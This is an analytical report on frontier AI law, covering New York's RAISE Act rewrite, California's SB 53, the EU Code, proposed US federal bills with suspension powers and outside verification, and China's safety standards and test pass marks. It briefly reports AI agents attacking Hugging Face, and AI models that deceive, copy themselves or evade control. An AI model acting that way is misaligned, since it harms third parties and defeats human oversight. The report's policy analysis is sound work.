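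On 9 December Hochul sent the sponsors a draft that crossed out their whole bill and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53. The American Prospect reports that the draft cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million for any violation. It also reports that the investor Ron Conway, a longstanding opponent of the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. The fundraisers show that opponents had access to the governor, but not that they influenced the draft.

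City & State (2025) reports that Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes had wanted a stronger law than California's SB 53, which they treated as a minimum. An anonymous source in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* complained that the minimum was suddenly becoming "the ceiling". Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) quotes the opposing argument that two large states with similar laws would in effect create a national standard.

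Hochul had more bargaining power than the sponsors, who would have needed two-thirds of each house to override a veto. They still won some concessions before she signed on 19 December. The final law allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations, up from $1 million in her draft. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the new state office are probably concessions too, since SB 53 has neither. Legislators introduced the agreed text as a new bill on 6 January 2026, and it became law on 27 March.

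Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from big technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

### The federal order of December 2025

The bargaining in Albany coincided with a fight over whether states should regulate AI at all. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws when Newsom released the experts' report in June 2025. The Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) attacked the proposal. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

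President Trump then turned to an executive order, which he signed on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent out her draft. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal funding, including broadband grants, from states with such laws. The order could not override state laws by itself, since only Congress or a court can do that. But it gave governors a reason to avoid laws that stood out, and some people were already proposing SB 53 as a model for a national law.

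### How the EU Code was negotiated

The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU Code, among them Yoshua Bengio. They took comments from around a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Signing was voluntary, and a code that no developer signed would have been of little use, so developers had a kind of influence that no company had in California. But a company that didn't sign would still have to satisfy the AI Act.

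Meta said early in 2025 that the draft requirements were unworkable, and in April the American government wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. The same month two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had separate workshops with the drafters while civil society had much less access. Civil society groups also protested when the third draft made it largely optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. The final Code does not include these risks among the four systemic risks it names, but signatories must consider them when they look for others. Developers got more of what they wanted, as the final Code dropped the fixed security level and moved the state-of-the-art standard for mitigations into a recital.

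Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. The safety chapter is the longest and most technical part of the Code, so xAI's choice suggests that detailed safeguards did not deter every reluctant company.

### Four explanations

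Cost is a plausible reason why annual audits were removed from RAISE and SB 53, since developers would have paid for one every year. Andreessen Horowitz had called such oversight burdensome for start-ups. But cost does not explain why the shutdown duty was dropped, since a developer could meet it fairly cheaply on its own servers.

SB 1047's testing rules changed because of **doubt that they would work**. The bill originally required developers to specify their tests before training began. Anthropic objected that a training run can last months and nobody can plan every test that far ahead. The August amendments replaced this with a requirement to record specific tests before release, and Calvin gives much the same reason for the change. Similar doubts cannot explain why a developer need not report stolen weights until someone is hurt, because a short report of a theft is feasible.

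**Fear of harming open-weight models** was a major reason SB 1047's shutdown clause was narrowed. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that the June amendments responded to this concern, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) reports that Wiener cited the limit to models "controlled by the developer" as a concession to open-source critics. By August the clause no longer covered downloaded copies, so this fear is a weaker explanation for why SB 53 has no shutdown requirement at all. It does not explain why contractors lost whistleblower protection. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about whistleblowers, but Anthropic had asked for contractors to be left out.

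**The threat of pre-emption** may explain why Hochul dropped New York's release ban when she replaced the state's own text with California's. The timing suggests this, but she could have made the same choice only because the industry preferred California's law. Pre-emption cannot explain why California gave up the Frontier Model Division in August 2024, long before the executive order. The order also did not stop Illinois from passing an audit requirement in May 2026.

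### Unworkable rules or the companies' terms?

On one reading, legislators dropped measures that would not have worked. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify a model's safety before training it and, read literally, to be able to shut down copies running on other people's computers. A committed supporter of regulation could give up both requirements. Some of the bill's faults were real, although Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that opponents exaggerated several of them, including the reach of the shutdown requirement.

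The other reading is that the regulated companies set the terms. SB 53 grants nearly everything Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the requests that the legislators behind SB 1047 had refused. This does not prove that Anthropic shaped the law, since the expert report also pointed towards disclosure. The companies were also divided. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it and employees of leading AI firms signed a letter in its favour.

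The summer amendments to SB 1047 mostly support the first reading, because many of them addressed a specific fault in the text. New York's rewrite supports the second, because a $10 million fine is no harder to administer than a $1 million one, and nobody had yet tested the release ban.

SB 53 also lacks the stronger incentives Anthropic wanted, such as greater liability for catastrophes, which were the only part of its proposal that would have put pressure on companies with weak protocols. In its August letter, Anthropic warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 does require companies to keep the promises in their frameworks.

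## Safeguards in proposed US federal bills

The state laws let developers choose most of their own safeguards. The main proposals in Congress would give more of that choice to a federal regulator, or to private organisations licensed by the government. None is law. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 and the MONITOR Act of December 2026 are bills, while the Great American AI Act and the SAFE AI Act are still discussion drafts, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

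### Licences and federal tests, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) published the first detailed proposal, a one-page framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The state bills later included these measures without requiring a licence.

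In December 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616). The bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, the advanced chips used to train them and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. It lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part, and would have to hand over its code and model weights on request. The fine for deploying anyway would be at least $1 million a day. The department would design the tests and use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress.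 The bill does not list the safeguards a developer must have.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

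The 269-page draft set duties for frontier developers that were close to those in the state laws. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, covers the draft's sections on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers. The draft gave a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would write voluntary standards for AI security and receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would also license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' safety practices.

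The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definitions with those in the state laws. Under the draft, a company counted as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. A well-funded start-up with no sales would therefore have had no duties, whereas the state laws at least require it to report incidents. But the draft counted an event as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt.

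The draft had little chance of passing as it stood. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, another law firm briefing, reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee, because some companies and several members of Congress, including leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, opposed it.

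### The FRONTIER Act and its three sizes of developer

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill that dealt only with frontier AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill is H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three sizes, and larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones. To determine their size, companies count revenue and spending over the previous three years.

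| Size | Which companies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

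A company has to meet both financial tests to move into a higher size group. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion on AI research but not yet sold anything would be in the lowest group, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. The regulator could not correct this, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them. For the same reason, it could not extend the bill to smaller models if better training methods made them as dangerous as today's largest.

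A large developer's framework would have to cover nine topics, nearly all of them also on California's list. The main difference from California is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. For example, the Under Secretary could reject a framework that promised only "suitable" tests for biological risks, and require the company to name the tests and the score at which it would act.

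The bill's wording may not achieve this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the bill's section on frameworks does not mention them, and the bill's penalties apply only to violations of that section. A developer could therefore argue that it owes no penalty for a framework that covers all nine topics but falls short of the regulations, though adding one sentence to the bill would resolve the ambiguity.

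The bill's incident rules are stronger than the states'. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. A blog post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that three of its four kinds of incident require no harm, and that the June draft allowed 15 days. The Under Secretary could also require more information in each report than the short statement the states require.

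Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, the same as California's limit, but each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that published no framework for 60 days could owe $60 million. The US attorney general could sue under the federal act, as could the attorneys general of states that chose to take part.

### Independent verification organisations

The yearly audit of a large developer would check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, which could be a company or a non-profit, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. No state law requires that judgement. The developer would have to give the organisation access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The organisation would examine the developer's internal use of its models as well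 as the models it released, and would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months.

The organisation would judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This differs from the negligence test that SB 1047 used, which asks whether a further precaution would be worth its cost. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose that:

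- a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected loss is $1 billion;
- its expected benefits are $5 billion;
- another safeguard would cost $50 million and halve the risk.

The model is acceptable without the safeguard under the FRONTIER Act's definition, but omitting it would be unreasonable under negligence law because the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $500 million. The more useful a model is, the more danger the definition allows. Expected benefits are also hard to check, and the developer is likely to have the most optimistic estimate.

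If the organisation recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do. The organisation would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. The bill does not directly require the developer to follow the recommendations, but the Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory. Unless those regulations required action, a developer that answered on time but refused every recommendation would mainly risk bad publicity, because it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. It might also face an emergency order.

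As in Illinois, the developer would choose and pay the independent verification organisation that checks it. But the organisation would also need to keep its federal licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified proved not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This gives the organisation a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, even at the risk of losing a client. The threat of revocation would be less convincing if only two or three organisations had licences, because revoking one could leave a developer with nobody to hire. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of organisations, their capacity and their independence from the AI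 industry.

The bill also protects these organisations from lawsuits if a model they assessed contributes to a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would want this work if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection is probably necessary. But an organisation that did a careless assessment in good faith would owe the victims nothing, so its main risk would be losing its licence.

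The assessments would also have started late. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the licensing regulations would have been due by 30 June. If the first suitable organisation had then got its licence on 1 October 2027, very large developers would have had until October 2028 to hire one, and the first reports might not have appeared until the spring of 2029.

### The power to suspend a model

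The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover a model's training, its release or the developer's internal use of it. It would normally extend to modified versions, including fine-tuned ones, and to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

An independent verification organisation that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

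| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 5 March | Its deadline for telling the Secretary |
| 6 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 16 March | The developer's last day to ask for a hearing |
| 15 April | The Secretary's deadline for a decision, if the developer asked on the last day |
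| 20 April | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |

A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. After a provisional order, the Secretary would have only five days from the hearing deadline to issue the final order, and could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. Until there was a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

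The threshold for an order may be lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the disaster is not close. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend a model that gave real help with biological weapons even if nobody was known to be planning an attack. A court might well give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

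The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, and agencies would have to give written reasons and inform Congress. The drawback is that officials could not use other emergency powers in such cases. For example, they could not use the AI Kill Switch Act unless Congress added an express reference to the procedure.

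### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft included a threshold for blocking a model's release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it would make it legally harder than before for the federal government to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later.

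If Congress sets a high threshold for using a new power and rules out existing powers with lower thresholds, companies gain a clearer idea of when the government may intervene, but a dangerous model that falls just short of the new threshold becomes harder to stop. The critics' objection therefore depends on whether the new power would replace the old ones. If it only added to them, the government would be no worse off, even with a very high threshold.

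Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The company had earlier taken a firmer public position on federal law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a ten-year ban on state AI regulation "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks.

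### Government standards and approval before release

The proposals of November and December 2026 went further than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Targeted News Service dates their discussion draft to 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. By then, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

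All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues. The bills differ on who evaluates a model and who decides what is safe enough.

The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verification organisations and is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would largely choose their own safeguards.

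**The MONITOR Act** also uses independent verification organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This revives the licensing idea from the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework, but would license models instead of companies. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring it (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

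**The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before developers released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing before internal use closes a gap in the state laws, under which a company can use a new model in its own research and send officials a summary of the risks months later. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from the congressman's office, points out that the public does not always see the most advanced models. The release announced a narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own.

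The SAFE AI Act would go beyond monitoring by letting CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing a model, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. An inspector could check a company's records to see whether it had used, for example, more than three times as much computing power for a new model as for the last. A limit on capabilities would need an agreed measure, and a company might not know that it had exceeded the limit until training was over. But a company could comply with a limit on computing power and still make rapid progress through better training methods.

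The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors seem to have had in mind cases like the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Senators have separately discussed a duty of care for developers, which would work much like SB 1047's standard of reasonable care.

| Proposal | Fixed in the text | Left to a regulator | Timing |
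|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Participation in federal tests; daily fines | The tests | Programme to start within 90 days |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection | Voluntary standards; licences for verification organisations | State laws overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Framework topics, yearly audits, 72-hour incident reports, outside assessment | Minimum requirements for frameworks; licences for verification organisations | Emergency orders at once; frameworks and audits after a year; assessments a year after the first suitable licence |
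| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Tests before release and internal use; liability | Safety standards; limits on growth; levels of human oversight | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval before release | Approval of each model | Before each release |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and its 18-month delay the biggest problem. Even if Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would not have applied until July 2028. The delay is hard to avoid when a statute leaves the standards to a regulator, which must hire staff before it can write them. A statute that named the safeguards could take effect sooner but would go out of date faster. The sponsors included the emergency power to address the delay, since it needs no detailed standards.

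Government evaluators have advantages over private ones because they do not depend on the developer for income and can use classified information about weapons. But the government has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and a political appointee could tell its evaluators to be lenient with a favoured company. Independent verification organisations could pay better and would face less political pressure, but they would have closer ties to their clients.

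### Pre-emption: a floor or a ceiling

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal law that sets a floor lets states add stricter duties, while under a ceiling states cannot require more than the federal law does in the areas it covers. For example, if a federal law set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, California could demand a report within 24 hours only if the deadline were a floor.

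The White House had wanted to limit state regulation of AI since its December 2025 executive order, and CSIS notes that it published recommendations for national AI legislation in March 2026. The proposals in Congress then changed considerably in six months.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development | Three years |
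| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports relating to catastrophic risk | No end date |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | No stronger state laws | – |

The June preemption clause caused Trahan trouble even before she published it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought the clause could override all three enacted frontier laws. The July version covered fewer subjects but would have lasted until Congress changed it. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets.

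The July clause was also oddly drafted. It barred states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. California could have argued that SB 53's obligations were not new because the law was already in force. The clause also left out some of the strictest measures that states had considered. A requirement that developers be able to shut a model down is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so a state could apparently still have enacted one. The bill would then have displaced SB 53, a mild law on publishing a framework, while permitting a state law much closer to SB 1047. State whistleblower protections also seem to have fallen outside the clause, which mattered because the July bill contained none of its own.

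Supporters of a ceiling argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, who preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". Having one auditor, one incident form and one regulator would be simpler. The benefit would be small at present, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, but it would grow if more states passed laws with different wording.

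A ceiling is riskier when the federal law leaves the safeguards to a regulator. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed the Under Secretary who set the minimum requirements. An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could have set very weak ones, and states could not have compensated by adding their own duties in the areas the bill covered. A floor would leave state laws in place even if the federal rule were weak. A strong regulator could raise standards nationwide under either system, so the choice between them matters most when the regulator is weak or slow.

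None of the three bills under discussion in December would override stronger state laws, a shift Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy welcomed the fact that it would let Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

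The FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican sponsor because of the change. Obernolte, who had sought pre-emption from the start, was not formally a sponsor of the revised bill in early December, though Trahan was still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act was then the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, and Maloy was its only Republican sponsor. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help bills that do not override state laws, but President Trump could still veto them. In November he told foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation".

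## China's safety framework and standards

China already checks AI services before the public can use them, as the United States would under the MONITOR Act. The Chinese check mainly covers content. It has pass marks for how often a chatbot avoids forbidden or discriminatory answers, but none for whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. China addresses those dangers mostly in a separate advisory document, the AI Safety Governance Framework.

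### Three layers

The binding part of China's framework is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with other agencies in 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that these measures govern AI services directly, while technical documents add practical detail. Under Article 17, providers must assess the security of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots, and register it with the authorities.

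The technical documents come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The first was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The successor to TC260-003, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its full text is in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

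| Layer | Main texts | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding on services offered to the public |
| Technical standards | TC260-003, 2024; GB/T 45654-2025 | Indirect, through registration |
| Advice | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | None |

PAI Platform's database entry *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists GB/T 45654 as a recommended national standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But its drafters wrote it to support registration and testing, and officials can use it to judge whether a service is safe enough, so a company that ignores it risks failing to register.

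Companies helped write these texts. The organisations that drafted GB/T 45654 include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### How a company registers a service

TC260-003 describes the safety assessment that a provider submits when it registers. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. For each provision in the document, the assessor records whether the service conforms, does not conform, or falls outside the provision, and gives evidence for the answer. If the provider does the assessment itself, the report must have the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of checking legality. The legal representative may also fill one of the other two roles.

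TC260-003 lets a provider replace a listed measure with another if it explains the alternative in detail and proves that the alternative achieves the same safety effect. The EU Code has a similar rule for its security measures. A provider that has tried and failed to meet a requirement must describe what it has done and how it plans to comply. The assessment report concludes that the service meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all. TC260-003 leaves the authorities to decide whether a service that partially meets the requirements may register.

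The document also requires anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to use a registered one, so a start-up could not use an unregistered foreign model. GB/T 45654 no longer contains this clause.

Registration has two gaps that matter for frontier models. Both standards define a generative AI service as one offered to the public, so a company could use a much more capable model in its own research without assessing it under either standard. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. A company that publishes a model's weights without running a service may also fall outside the definition of a provider, because that definition refers to interactive and programmable interfaces.

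### The numerical minimums

Both standards list the same 31 safety risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31.

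The standards then set minimum numbers for checking the training data and the model.

| What the provider checks | Minimum | Status in TC260-003 | Status in GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5 per cent illegal or unhealthy content | Required | Required |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items, 96 per cent acceptable | Required | Reference method |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of the data, 98 per cent acceptable | Required | Reference method |
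| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | Recommended | Reference method |
| Question bank for testing answers | 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Recommended | Reference method |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions, 90 per cent acceptable | Required | 90 per cent required; sample size in reference method |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500, at least 95 per cent refused | Rate and sample required; bank size recommended | Reference method |
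| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500, at most 5 per cent refused | Rate and sample required; bank size recommended | Reference method |

Under TC260-003, failing a recommended provision does not affect the report's overall conclusion. GB/T 45654 moves most of the numbers into an appendix marked "for reference" and keeps only the 5 per cent limit and the 90 per cent pass mark in its main text. This makes the newer standard looser on paper, but officials can still apply the appendix when a company registers. GB/T 45654 also lets each provider choose how many times a user can enter illegal or unhealthy information before the provider takes measures such as suspension. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day.

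The second refusal test limits refusals, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The test's questions, which the chatbot should answer, include ones about China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

GB/T 45654 is stricter in other respects. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker control a model's behaviour. However, under the reference method for this requirement, assessors only check that the provider has a technical solution and records of using it. The method sets no minimum number of backdoors that the inspection must find. CSET, which translated the standard into English, has doubts about how far China can enforce the more stringent measures when its companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

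### What a 90 per cent pass mark can show

Suppose a provider tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions and 900 of the answers are acceptable. The chatbot passes with 100 failures. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about two percentage points. The true rate of acceptable answers would probably be between 88 and 92 per cent.

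That is precise enough to detect common faults. A chatbot would almost never pass with a true rate of 85 per cent and would almost always pass with 95 per cent. A test of 1,000 questions should reveal whether a model often repeats insults about people from a particular region, if enough of the questions concern regional discrimination.

The test is much less informative about rare faults. A model that fails 0.3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 1,000 questions without a failure (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), so that failure rate would still be possible even if all 1,000 answers were acceptable. At that rate, a service that answers ten million questions a day would give about 30,000 unacceptable answers a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million acceptable answers in a row.

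The pass mark also doesn't depend on how serious each failure is. An offensive joke and working instructions for a nerve agent each count as one of the 100 permitted failures. A model can even pass after failing every question in a category. For example, the question bank needs at least 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism and extremism. If it has 50 out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably could still pass with up to 75 other failures.

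The result also depends on the questions, which the company writes itself. They must cover all 31 risks but can be easy. GB/T 45654 suggests that developers use a bank of test questions to improve a model and then retest it. If a company used the same questions for the registration test, its score would partly measure how well the model had learned those questions. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

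The sample of training data has similar limits. At a pass mark of 96 per cent, a reviewer who reads 4,000 items can find 160 bad ones and still approve the data. A sample of that size from a billion documents would almost certainly miss a single detailed recipe for a pathogen. The requirement to filter all the data before training offers better protection, but the filter only has to look for the listed content risks, which do not include knowledge of weapons.

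Experts who deliberately try to extract dangerous help, as the EU Code requires, can learn more about catastrophic faults from a few hundred well-chosen attempts than from a larger random sample.

### How far the standards reach frontier risks

TC260-003 addressed frontier risks in one sentence of its general provisions. Providers were told to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The assessment covered only the later chapters, so a provider could do nothing about deception or weapons and still report that its service fully met the requirements. The main text of GB/T 45654 omits the sentence.

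Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. Instructions for a bomb, for example, could fall under terrorism, national security or the general category of content prohibited by law. But neither standard requires a provider to test with questions about weapons, and a test of single answers cannot show whether an AI agent would break out of a secure environment.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They do not expect that to change, but they see growing official attention in the AI Safety Governance Framework to weapons, open-source models and loss of control.

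### The Framework and its three versions

TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a toolbox and describes it as preparation for more detailed rules. New versions followed in September 2025 and September 2026.

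| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Risks inherent in the technology; risks in its use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment | The same three, with separate headings for agents, robots and cyberattacks |
| Grading | Only a general idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk | Grading by similar factors |
| Guidelines | By type of organisation or user | By stage in a system's life | By stage, with an appendix on agents |
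| Loss of control | A possible future | A possible sudden leap in intelligence; emergency stops | Reported cases of models evading control |

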